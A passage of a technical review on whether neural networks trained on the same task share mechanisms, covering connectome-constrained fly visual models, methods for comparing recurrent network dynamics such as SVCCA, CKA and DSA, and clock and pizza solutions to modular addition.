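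Inexact reordering, however, depends on how densely the network is connected. Suppose we give unit B the role of unit A by copying A's connection strengths for every input they share and setting B's other incoming connections to zero. If the inputs are independent and equally strong, the correlation between B's total input and A's former input is the square root of the fraction of A's inputs that B shares. At 80 per cent connectivity this is √0.8, or about 0.89, and training can use B's remaining connections to make up some of the difference. At 10 per cent it is √0.1, or about 0.32. B also reaches about four fifths of A's targets in the dense network but only a tenth of them in the sparse one. Roles can therefore move between units almost intact in the dense network, provided that both units are excitatory or both inhibitory, but mostly have to stay where they are in the sparse network.

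Correlations should therefore fall as connectivity rises even if every copy at every level uses the same mechanism. The hypothesis that dense networks allow more mechanisms predicts the same fall, so we can't use the values 0.85 and 0.38 to decide between the two explanations.

The pruning suggests a further reason for the fall. A connection that survives until only 10 per cent remain was probably one of the strongest in the reference network, so a copy that inherits the sparse wiring also inherits information about strengths. At 80 per cent, the wiring reveals only which connections were weakest. Sparse wiring drawn at random might produce a lower correlation than 0.85 for that reason. (Real brains also prune connections as they develop, so this may make the simulation more realistic, but it makes the effect of sparseness itself harder to isolate.)

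The version with estimated strengths doesn't answer the question either. If a copy starts near the reference network's strengths and is penalized for moving away from them, each unit will tend to have the same role as in the reference network. That would raise the correlation whether the estimates ruled out other mechanisms or only other arrangements of the same one.

The simplest next test is to pair the units again by their activity, for example with the soft matching score that Khosla and Williams proposed. If the dense networks' median rose from 0.38 to near 0.85, most of the mismatch would be due to units having changed places. If it stayed low, the next step would be to fit a linear map between corresponding layers and test it on new images, which would detect the same signals even if the units combined them differently.

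Such a comparison needs a control. All these networks sort images into the same ten digits, so their last layers will resemble one another however they arrive at the answer. A more convincing test would be an intervention that uses the fitted weights to translate the reference network's third-layer activity into activity for the copy, then runs the copy's remaining layers on the result. If the copy made the same mistakes on the same images as the reference network, the two would very likely share more than the final answer.

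The methods Lappalainen and colleagues describe include only the correlation between corresponding units. They did not pair the units again or compare whole populations. Their simulation therefore shows that dense wiring makes single neurons harder to predict, but not whether it also increases the number of mechanisms.

### When the name of the neuron matters

A good objection is that fly researchers may not care whether a model has the right mechanism in the wrong cells, because they do experiments on particular cells.

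Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) describe how this works in practice in *Connectomes*, a review of research on wiring diagrams. Geneticists have bred lines of flies in which an experimenter can switch a few neurons, sometimes only one, on or off. In one project, researchers used the measured wiring to simulate the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart of the spinal cord. Their model predicted that stimulating a previously untested neuron, DNb08, would set off rhythmic leg movements. When they stimulated it in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically. A model that produced the same rhythm through a different neuron would have led them to stimulate the wrong one.

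For this purpose a correlation of 0.38 is poor, whatever its cause, and the simulation gives good reason to choose a sparse circuit or measure connection strengths when predicting named neurons from wiring and a task. Requiring fixed identity is also reasonable in the fly, because most of its cell types look alike from one individual to the next. However, Kyllmann and Keesey note that about a third of the types defined in one connectome could not be found reliably in another.

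None of this makes the inference about mechanisms valid. A prediction about DNb08 can fail because the model has the wrong mechanism or because it has put the right one in the wrong place. Fixing the first problem may take other equations or another task, while a few recordings from well-chosen cells could be enough to fix the second.

### Cells that prefer the wrong direction

The 50 fly models provide a second test, because they share one wiring diagram but make different predictions for some cells. In real flies, the T4c cell responds most strongly to upward motion. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the models by how their T4c cells responded to film clips and found three clusters.

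| T4c cells in the cluster | Average task error |
|---|---|
| prefer upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The error is the average distance between the estimated and the true motion. Liu (2026) reports in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that always answering "no motion" gives an error of 5.77. The correct cluster improves on that by 0.473, and the reversed cluster loses only 0.019, or 4 per cent, of this improvement. When Liu recalculated the errors of the released models, they differed from the stored values by 0.07 on average, which is more than the gap between any two clusters.

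The cause of the reversal can be traced. In the correct models, T4c receives fast excitation from cells in the centre of its patch of the scene and slower inhibition from cells just above the centre, including a type called Mi4. A bright edge moving upward reaches the centre first, so T4c has already responded by the time the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downward reaches the Mi4 cells first, so their delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation from the centre and suppresses it. Another type, Mi9, can inhibit T4c from the opposite side, but it responds to darkening, so a bright edge does not trigger this inhibition.

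In the reversed models, Mi4 responds to darkening and Mi9 to brightening. The inhibition that a bright edge triggers now comes from below, and T4c prefers downward motion.

The training did not penalise this exchange. The decoder learned together with the fly network, so it could learn to read activity in T4c as downward motion as easily as upward. Lappalainen and colleagues also flipped and rotated the film clips at random to get more training material, which made the directions of motion largely interchangeable.

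Both the correct and the reversed models detect motion by combining fast excitation from the centre with delayed inhibition from one side. They share a mechanism if that means the algorithm, but not if it means the causal organisation of named cells. Blocking Mi4 should do the most damage to T4c's direction tuning in the correct models, whereas blocking Mi9 should do the most damage in the reversed ones. Recordings have shown that the real Mi4 responds to brightening and the real Mi9 to darkening, so the reversed solution is wrong as an account of the fly's cells.

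The reversed models of Lappalainen and colleagues aren't perfect mirror images either. Liu constructed a perfect one by reflecting the wiring, so that an input from two columns above a cell came from two columns below it, and likewise for every other connection. With its parameters unchanged, the mirrored network responds to any film as the original responds to the same film rotated by 180 degrees. Every cell keeps its type, partners and way of responding, and only the directions change. The reversed models keep the original wiring, but two cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, have traded roles. These have different partners and numbers of synapses, so neither can take over the other's role exactly.

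One could measure how far the resemblance goes by showing the reversed models the film turned by 180 degrees, pairing their Mi4 with the correct models' Mi9 and vice versa, and checking how well all the other cell types agree. The dark-edge cells, T5, would be especially interesting because they receive their main inputs from other cells, so a model might reverse T4 and leave T5 as it is. Such a model would not be a mirrored fly, because upward motion of a bright edge and of a dark edge would activate cells with opposite labels.

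Liu's mirrored network also shows that a score that depends on fixed identities can be badly misleading. With the parameters and decoder of a model trained on the real wiring, the mirrored network had a median error of 7.01, worse than the 5.77 for always answering "no motion", because the decoder now reported motion in the wrong direction. A network whose synapse counts Liu had scrambled, destroying the spatial pattern of each cell's inputs, scored 5.74. The mirrored network did worse than the scrambled one in all 50 models. But turning the decoder round as well brings the mirrored network's error to within a median of 0.07 of the original's, so it would be wrong to conclude from the first score that the mirrored wiring cannot detect motion.

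### One wiring diagram, many solutions

Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction tuning (correlation 0.60), and suggested that task error might help identify the realistic models. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026) cast doubt on this in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, where they retrained the ensembles under nominally identical conditions. Task performance stayed similar, but the cluster with the lowest error did not reliably match the recordings. Small changes in the performance measure also reordered the clusters, which isn't surprising given gaps as small as 0.019.

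Averages across the ensemble can also hide what individual models do. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that none of the released models has the correct direction selectivity in all the T4 and T5 subtypes. This matters especially for claims about mechanism, because a median over 50 models can have the right tuning for every cell without being a network that has a mechanism.

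Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, examined all 50 models individually. Each has eight subtypes of T4 and T5, for a total of 400 preferred directions. Of these, 190 lay within 45 degrees of the direction known from real flies, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Dhawan also tried rotating and reflecting the whole map of expected directions, but no other version fitted the ensemble better. The errors are therefore not explained by a single reflection shared by all the models, though some individual models may still be reversed.

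Dhawan then intervened on the models, which reveals more about their causal organisation than tuning can. He silenced the output of all the T4 and T5 cells and counted how many of eight test clips still produced each model's usual answer. The count fell to two or fewer in 40 models but remained at six or more in two others. Mirror images cannot account for this difference, because reversing a model exchanges roles among the subtypes of T4 and T5, and silencing all eight subtypes affects a model and its mirror image alike.

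Dhawan points out that the decoder reads T4 and T5 directly, so silencing them removes eight of its 34 inputs. The models may therefore have differed in how much their decoders relied on those inputs rather than in how the fly network detects motion. A second experiment avoids this problem by ignoring the decoder and testing only whether T4 and T5 keep the tuning they had in the intact model. When only the cell types in the anatomically established motion pathways were active, at least six of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes kept their tuning in only four of the 50 models. Dhawan then started from a core of 21 cell types and added others one at a time, choosing the most helpful at each step. Within 15 additions, 25 of the 50 models reached the same standard. Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, Mi4 in 17 and Mi9 in 16.

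A step-by-step search like this can miss smaller or different sets, so the exact lists are unreliable. But the results suggest that networks trained on the same task with the same wiring diagram came to depend on different parts. This is better evidence for different mechanisms than a low correlation between units, because it comes from interventions. Sparseness also doesn't guarantee a single solution, since the fly model's solutions vary even though it has fewer than one in a thousand of the possible connections among its neurons and only 734 free parameters.

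The model's wiring is also incomplete. Kyllmann and Keesey report that *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (Nern, Loesche and colleagues, 2025) found around 350 previously undescribed visual cell types. Models that include them might converge on fewer or more solutions.

### When parameters favour the real wiring

If the wiring determines much of the mechanism, a network with the fly's wiring should learn differently from one with random wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, tested this on the same visual model. When both networks started from parameters previously fitted to the real wiring, the network with the real wiring had a lower error after five training steps (0.514 against 0.698). When both started from the same untrained parameters, the difference disappeared. The experiment shows that the first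 comparison was biased, but it provides very little evidence about the wiring's eventual effect, because Dhiman followed the learning for only ten steps, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues trained for about 250,000.

Liu looked for the same bias in two other circuits of the fly's brain. One is the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, where Kenyon cells send signals to output neurons. Liu's model learned to associate odours with reward or punishment, and Liu compared the real output wiring with versions that shuffled which Kenyon cell had which outputs. With parameters chosen so that the model with the real wiring learned well, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher than the shuffled versions on a memory scale where 1 is perfect. The difference was the same when each wiring had its own best parameters. But when Liu used only parameters consistent with what physiologists know about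 the cells, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

The outcome depended on one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. Imaging of living flies implies a share of about 44 per cent. Around that value, the model with the fly's wiring learned adequately in only one of 120 parameter settings. Flies do learn about smells, so Liu concludes that the model lacks something the animal has. Adjusting the parameters until the model performs the task would have hidden this fault by selecting values that the imaging excludes. Training on a task carries the same risk, because it finds parameters that work in the model but may differ from the animal's.

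The fly's compass gave a much firmer result. This circuit represents the direction the fly is facing as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons, and the bump has to persist in the dark. Liu tested 400 parameter settings and found that the real wiring held a bump in 42 per cent of them, while completely rewired versions never did. Here the function depends on the wiring over a wide range of parameters, so there are fewer other ways for a model to perform the task.

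Even then the wiring has to be right. Yad and Nabila (2026) compared reconstructions of the compass circuit in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*. According to Liu's summary, the differences between reconstructions can be as large as those between individual flies, and can stop a trained model from working.

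## Thousands of recurrent networks trained on the same tasks

Most recurrent networks that neuroscientists train have no wiring diagram like the fly's, so unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another. Researchers instead compare whole populations of units to find out whether two networks work the same way, and the answer depends heavily on the method of comparison.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues showed this on a large scale in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained four architectures: a plain ("vanilla") recurrent network and three others, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM, which have gates that control how much of the old activity carries over at each step. They combined each architecture with two choices of f (tanh, and ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), three sizes (64, 128 and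 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

The first of the three tasks is the three-bit flip-flop, in which each of three input channels occasionally carries a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest pulse on each channel. In the second, the network must produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. The third is context-dependent integration, in which the network receives two noisy streams and a cue, and must keep a running total of the stream that the cue picks out.

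### Comparing the shape of activity

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared the geometry of the networks' activity, using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Two networks receive the same inputs, and the researcher records every unit at every step. SVCCA discards the directions in which each network's activity varies least, usually keeping about 95 per cent of the variance. It then finds the weighted sum of the first network's activity and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly, and repeats this for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity is the average of these correlations, and the distance is one minus that average.

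They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which needs no search. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activities, with a row for each moment, a column for each unit, and each column's average subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one population's activity is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. SVCCA is more permissive. Apart from its first step, it allows any invertible linear map, so it could give a perfect score to the two-unit amplifying network and its diagonal counterpart, which respond very differently to noise.

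Both measures grouped the networks by architecture, although all had learned the same task. SVCCA also grouped them by f.

Geometry can also make two networks look alike when only one of them can do the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave the inputs of the integration task to trained vanilla networks and to untrained ones with random weights. In their example, a trained tanh network had an average correlation of 0.72 with a trained ReLU network and correlated at about 0.8 with two untrained networks. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were closer to each other on average than to tanh networks. This is probably because all the networks received the same inputs, which strongly affect activity whatever the weights are.

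### Comparing fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues' second comparison was of the networks' dynamics. They held the input constant, with no pulses or noise, and searched numerically for fixed points, states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged. They also accepted states that changed very slowly compared with the task. Around each of these states, they approximated the network by a linear system to find the directions in which a small disturbance shrinks or grows.

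A typical flip-flop network has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. Saddle points between them attract activity from some directions and repel it in others. A pulse that changes the second bit pushes the state out of its corner and past a saddle, and the state then settles into the corner where only that bit differs. A network that stored each bit separately, with two stable states and an unstable one between them for each bit, would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 at the corners, 12 on the edges, 6 on the faces and 1 in the middle.

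To compare these structures, the researchers turned each network into a graph with its fixed points as nodes. They started the network a small distance from a fixed point, let it run, and noted where it ended up. They did this 100 times for each fixed point to estimate the probability of moving from it to any other. A stable point leads only to itself, and a saddle leads to two or more stable points nearby. They put the fixed points in a standard order based on the output each produces, wrote the probabilities as a table, and measured the distance between two networks' tables.

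In the flip-flop task, the graphs were very similar across architectures and choices of f. The sine-wave networks also all had the same structure, with a single fixed point for each frequency at the centre of a circular path, and activity near that point oscillated at roughly the required frequency. Networks with clearly different geometry could therefore share a dynamical structure, which is direct evidence that different patterns of activity need not mean different mechanisms.

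The agreement had limits. The comparison works only if two networks have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number. These made up less than 10 per cent of the population but were the most likely to have a different solution. In the integration task, nearly all the networks had an approximate line attractor for each context, yet the graphs still grouped them by f. Vanilla networks kept the running total in a single pattern of activity, whereas gated networks spread it over many. The flip-flop graphs also leave out the pulses, because the researchers switched them off to find the fixed points. Two networks could therefore have the same graph even if a pulse moved them between corners by different routes.

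### One task, several algorithms

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They began with a network of two neurons and four weights, which starts in the state (1, 0) and must be in the state (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 copies from random weights and found qualitatively different solutions. Some networks settled near the target and stayed there, some kept circling past it indefinitely, and others passed through it once before their activity died away. All of them solved the task, because it only required the network to be in the target state at the ten-unit mark.

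They then trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three larger tasks. One was interval reproduction, where a "Ready" pulse and a "Set" pulse arrive 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network must produce a "Go" pulse the same interval after Set. One solution works like a single countdown. The Ready pulse starts it at its longest setting, and the Set pulse moves it to the point where the time remaining equals the interval just measured. Another solution uses separate regions of activity for measuring the interval and reproducing it.

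The two solutions work equally well on trained intervals but respond differently when the Set pulse comes much too late. The countdown runs out, so the network produces Go before Set has arrived. In the other example, activity between the pulses goes round a closed loop, so the network can keep waiting.

Delayed discrimination gave a similar result. In this task, the network must compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a variable delay. Some networks held the first size at a nearly fixed point, while others held it in an oscillation. The oscillation did not show in the output during normal trials, but it did when the researchers used larger pulses and longer delays.

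Turner and colleagues sorted all the solutions by reducing each network to another kind of graph, which includes the effects of inputs and merges states that have the same output and the same possible past and future. Four types of graph covered 93 per cent of the interval-reproduction networks. The proportions varied with architecture, and the most common type among GRU networks did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks. Activity recorded during normal trials predicted a network's type better than chance but far from perfectly.

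*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same kind of variety in networks that switch between rhythms. Networks trained on one task with one loss function developed several internal structures, although most runs shared one feature, the relative independence of the units that produce the slow theta rhythm.

Turner and colleagues suggest that they disagree with Maheswaranathan and colleagues because the two groups used different tasks. The flip-flop, sine-wave and integration tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas Turner and colleagues' tasks require one only at the end of the trial, which leaves the earlier activity much less constrained. Their own results support this, since the networks they tested on context-dependent integration differed in degree but not in kind.

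### Comparing the rules of change

Counting fixed points requires restarting the network from any chosen state, which is not possible with a brain. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which needs only recordings of activity over time.

Their standard for sameness comes from mathematics. Suppose one system moves from state x to f(x) at each step, where f now stands for the whole update rule, and another moves from y to g(y). The systems are conjugate if a continuous, reversible map h pairs up their states so that

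h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

Updating and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating. The translation maps fixed points to fixed points and loops to loops, but it can change distances and angles.

Finding h directly is very hard, so DSA takes a detour. It first joins each recorded state to several earlier ones, which makes a much longer list of numbers. Described in enough measurements, even a nonlinear system changes in an approximately linear way, so the method can fit a matrix A that predicts the next list from the current one. It then compares the two systems' matrices:

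d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − CA₂C⁻¹‖

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections C, which change the basis as Q did in the echo network.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 flip-flop networks of 50 units, again varying the architecture and f. A geometric measure separated the architectures, but under DSA the networks mixed together at distances close to zero. They also tested the reverse case, using three simple decision-making systems with different dynamics and choosing inputs that made their average activity indistinguishable. One system had two stable states, one had a line attractor and one had a single fixed point. DSA still told them apart almost perfectly, because it used single noisy trials, and the way a system recovers from noise depends on its dynamics.

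In a third test, they started with a ring attractor, a closed loop of stable states like the one in the fly's compass. The DSA distance barely changed when they bent the ring into a different shape, but it rose sharply when they cut the ring into a line.

### What the distance can miss

DSA ignores inputs, so two identical networks can look different if they receive different inputs. In *InputDSA*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) fit one matrix for the network's own dynamics and another for the effect of its inputs. They built four systems from two sets of internal dynamics and two sets of input weights, and recorded only 2 of each system's 20 dimensions. DSA scored 0.6 and InputDSA scored 0.94, where 1 means perfect grouping by internal dynamics. InputDSA needs a record of the inputs, or a good substitute for one. *KoopSTD* (2025) addresses DSA's weakness with systems that change on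 several timescales at once, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version of DSA.

A more basic objection, from *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026), is that a rotation that aligns two matrices is not the same as a map that pairs up states. As a result, two conjugate systems can have a nonzero distance. Suppose one system halves its state at each step, x → x/2, and another divides its state by eight, y → y/8. They are conjugate through h(x) = x³, because (x/2)³ = x³/8. But their matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, which no rotation or reflection can change, so the distance is 0.375.

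DSA can also fail in the other direction, by treating different systems as the same. Godara and colleagues consider endless sequences of symbols that shift by one place at each step. After n steps, 2ⁿ sequences return to their starting state if there are two symbols, and 3ⁿ do if there are three, so no one-to-one pairing of states can preserve the dynamics. Yet the two systems' complete, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions are exact rotations of each other.

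To see how much this matters, Godara and colleagues took ten versions of a standard nonlinear system, the logistic map, and relabelled their states with a known smooth function. Relabelling should not affect which versions resemble each other, but as they made it stronger, the correlation between DSA's distances and the original ones fell below 0.5. Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, allows only alignments that come from a pairing of states, and its correlation stayed close to 1. However, they had given it a family of functions that included the correct one, and nobody knows of such a family for comparing two brains.

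Conjugacy may not be the right standard for every question either. The example with x³ shows that a memory that loses half its content at each step is conjugate to one that loses seven eighths, though the first is far more useful. DSA separates the two, which is an advantage when the question is how long an animal remembers.

### What makes networks more alike

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) used DSA to study when training leads to similar solutions. The latest version covers 3,400 networks, 50 for each of 68 conditions. The tasks were flip-flops with 3 to 32 bits, delayed discrimination, sine waves, and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction.

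They measured degeneracy at three levels. For behaviour, they made the trials (or, in delayed discrimination, the delay) twice as long as in training and calculated how much the networks' errors varied. For dynamics, they took the average DSA distance between networks. For weights, they used the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after the best possible relabelling of units:

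d(W₁, W₂) = min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖

where P ranges over all reorderings.

Huang and colleagues then varied four factors, including the strength of feature learning, which is the degree to which training reshapes a network's initial random responses to suit the task. When feature learning is weak, the network relies mostly on those initial responses.

| Factor | Variation in behaviour | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
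|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | falls | rises |
| Stronger feature learning | rises | falls | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | falls | falls | falls |

The first row supports Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways, but only for dynamics and behaviour. The weights moved further apart as the dynamics converged, so claims about wiring and dynamics can need opposite evidence. The first row also fits Turner and colleagues' explanation. When networks in delayed discrimination had to report the size of the difference as well as its sign, their dynamics became more alike and they developed additional line attractors.

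Comparing networks only on familiar inputs can be misleading, as the second row shows. Strong feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar during the task but their behaviour on longer trials more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks had fitted the training conditions too closely.

The effect of size had one exception. Huang and colleagues normally adjusted training so that feature learning stayed equally strong in larger networks. Without that adjustment, feature learning collapsed in the widest networks trained on the three-bit flip-flop task, and their dynamics varied more.

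Some of the changes in the weight column may reflect the scale of the weights rather than their arrangement. The distance is not relative to the size of the weights, so two networks with larger weights can be further apart even if their wiring differs in the same proportion. Strong feature learning moves weights further from their starting values, and the penalties shrink them. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of weights, which would bring even unrelated random matrices closer together as the networks grow.

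Even the most similar networks differed in their dynamics. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues compared two sets of activity from the same network. For the simplest flip-flop, this gave a distance of 0.011 to 0.013, and across all tasks the baseline was about a tenth of the distance between separately trained networks. This doesn't contradict the near-zero distances that Ostrow and colleagues found, because a small difference can still be real. But the scale of the score depends on settings such as the number of earlier states included, and no particular value separates networks that share a mechanism from those that don't. We also can't tell from an average distance whether the networks form a few distinct types, as in interval reproduction, or vary continuously.

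SVCCA did not follow the same pattern as DSA when the four factors changed, so a researcher who measured only geometry would have drawn different conclusions about what makes solutions converge.

In a later account of the study, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or penalties for finding a common mechanism, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for modelling differences between individuals. The modeller therefore partly decides how much the networks agree. If a penalty makes 50 networks converge, the brain will share their solution only if something similar constrains it.

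### Agreement that comes from training

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether the usual solutions are the only ones that training can reach. They trained a reference network normally, then trained a second network on the same task, penalizing it if its activity could linearly predict the reference network's. The penalty excluded activity that directly drives the output, since two networks with the same output must agree there.

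They chose this penalty because a network can score low on the more common measures while still using the same solution. It can run the reference solution in a few dimensions and fill the others with activity unrelated to the task, which can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

On context-dependent integration, all 40 ordinary networks had the familiar line attractors, while the penalised networks used oscillating activity instead. Penalised networks also learned the three-bit flip-flop without using fixed-point attractors to hold the bits, even though that task demands a correct output at every moment. The near-universal cube therefore depends on how researchers usually train networks as well as on the task. Finding it in thousands of networks is good evidence about what ordinary training produces, but much weaker evidence that a brain doing the same task must have it.

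Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain where such a preference could come from. Their task is about as simple as a memory task can be: a linear network of N units receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. With recurrent weights W, input weights b and readout weights c, the network succeeds if

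cᵀ exp((W − I)τ) b = 1

where I is the identity matrix. That is one equation for N² + 2N weights, so the task leaves almost everything open.

Keeping the weights as small as possible leads to a single pattern of activity that sustains itself, much like a line attractor, at least for delays longer than the units' time constant. Ordinary training from small random weights ends up close to this solution. Keeping total activity as low as possible leads to something like a chain, in which a faint signal passes through many patterns and grows until it reaches the output at the right time. The chain is very sensitive to noise. Connections and activity both use a brain's resources, and a brain also has to tolerate noise, so its best solution may lie between the two.

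The chain-like networks also reveal a weakness shared by the comparison methods. The patterns that account for most of the variance in these networks are not the ones that most influence the output during the delay, yet SVCCA starts by discarding low-variance activity and CKA gives it little weight. Ostrow and colleagues kept only the ten strongest dimensions of each flip-flop network before applying DSA, and Huang and colleagues kept 99 per cent of the variance. Such trimming may be harmless in networks that rely on attractors, but in a chain it could remove the activity that most influences the output.

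Qian and Pehlevan cite recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, in which low-variance activity had an unusually large effect on behaviour. A model came closest to this pattern when they combined robustness to noise with a moderate reduction in activity. To find out whether a model and such a circuit use low-variance activity in the same way, a researcher would have to disturb that activity and observe the output.

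## Networks that learn modular addition

On a clock face, 10 + 4 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo p works the same way on a clock with p hours, numbered 0 to p − 1. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. Researchers train small networks to do this addition, usually with a prime p such as 59 or 113.

Researchers can study these networks in unusual detail. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs (3,481 for p = 59), so they can test every one. Any function on the integers modulo p is also a sum of waves, so they know where to look for structure in a unit's activity.

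### A method that works at any frequency

Suppose that the activity of one unit follows the wave cos(2πka/p) as the input a runs from 0 to p − 1. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full cycles the wave completes. From such waves a network can give each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so p must divide k(a + b − c). Since p is prime and doesn't divide k, it must divide a + b − c. The correct answer therefore gets the highest score at every nonzero frequency.

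Take p = 11, a = 5 and b = 9. The sum is 14, so the correct answer is 3.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 3 | 0.42 | −0.96 | −0.14 | 1 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0.84 |
| Score at k = 7 | 0.84 | −0.14 | −0.65 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.84 | −0.96 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.96 |
| Sum | 1.26 | −1.10 | −0.80 | 2 | −0.80 | −1.10 | 1.26 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.12 |

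A network that uses only k = 3 and one that uses only k = 7 both answer 3, by the same method. But their tuning has nothing in common. Over the eleven inputs, a wave of frequency 3 and a wave of frequency 7 have a correlation of exactly zero, wherever each wave starts. No reordering of the units can change that, and neither can a linear map, because adding waves of frequency 3 only gives more waves of frequency 3. CKA is also zero. (This holds before the units apply f, which adds overtones that can overlap.)

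Renaming the numbers makes the two networks match. If the k = 7 network receives 2a in place of a, its wave has frequency 14, which is the same as frequency 3 on an eleven-hour clock. Every unit then behaves like a unit of the other network, and the answer is doubled too. Doubling preserves addition, so the steps of the computation don't change. Similarly, Liu's mirrored fly network matched the original once the film was turned round.

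### Waves in a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, discovered this method in a one-layer transformer trained with p = 113. Transformers are the design behind most language models. This one learns a list of values, called an embedding, to represent each number. An attention step then sets how much to take from each input, which lets the network multiply quantities from different inputs, and a layer of ordinary units follows.

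The embeddings consisted of waves at a handful of frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. In each of 433 of the 512 units, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent.

With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and p − k give the same cosine. If training picked five of them at random, two networks would have no frequency in common about 61 per cent of the time. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the choice of frequencies varies with the random starting weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists this choice among its open problems.

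The network also changed its mechanism during training while its accuracy on the training examples stayed perfect. It had memorised those examples after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it answered new questions well only after about 10,000. In between, the wave-based mechanism gradually replaced memorisation.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks with the same wave-like embeddings can combine a and b in two different ways. Each number a corresponds to the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p.

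The method that Nanda and colleagues described, now known as the clock, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. The pizza method instead takes the midpoint between the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that it may point the opposite way. The network then doubles the angle, which removes the ambiguity and needs only absolute values, easily built from ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero. The resulting score is

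|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, which is the pizza's weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the network can't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. For 5 and 9 with p = 11, the first factor is 0.96 at k = 3 but only 0.14 at k = 7. A pizza network can compensate by using several frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer together at another.

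Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which added the inputs. They used two measures to tell the clock and pizza methods apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to the same small change in the embedding of a or b. It should be 1 for a pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and lower for a clock. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on a − b, as in a pizza.

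| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also reduced the embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b. When they blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions, networks switched from pizza to clock quite abruptly, and wider networks switched at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to use both methods at once.

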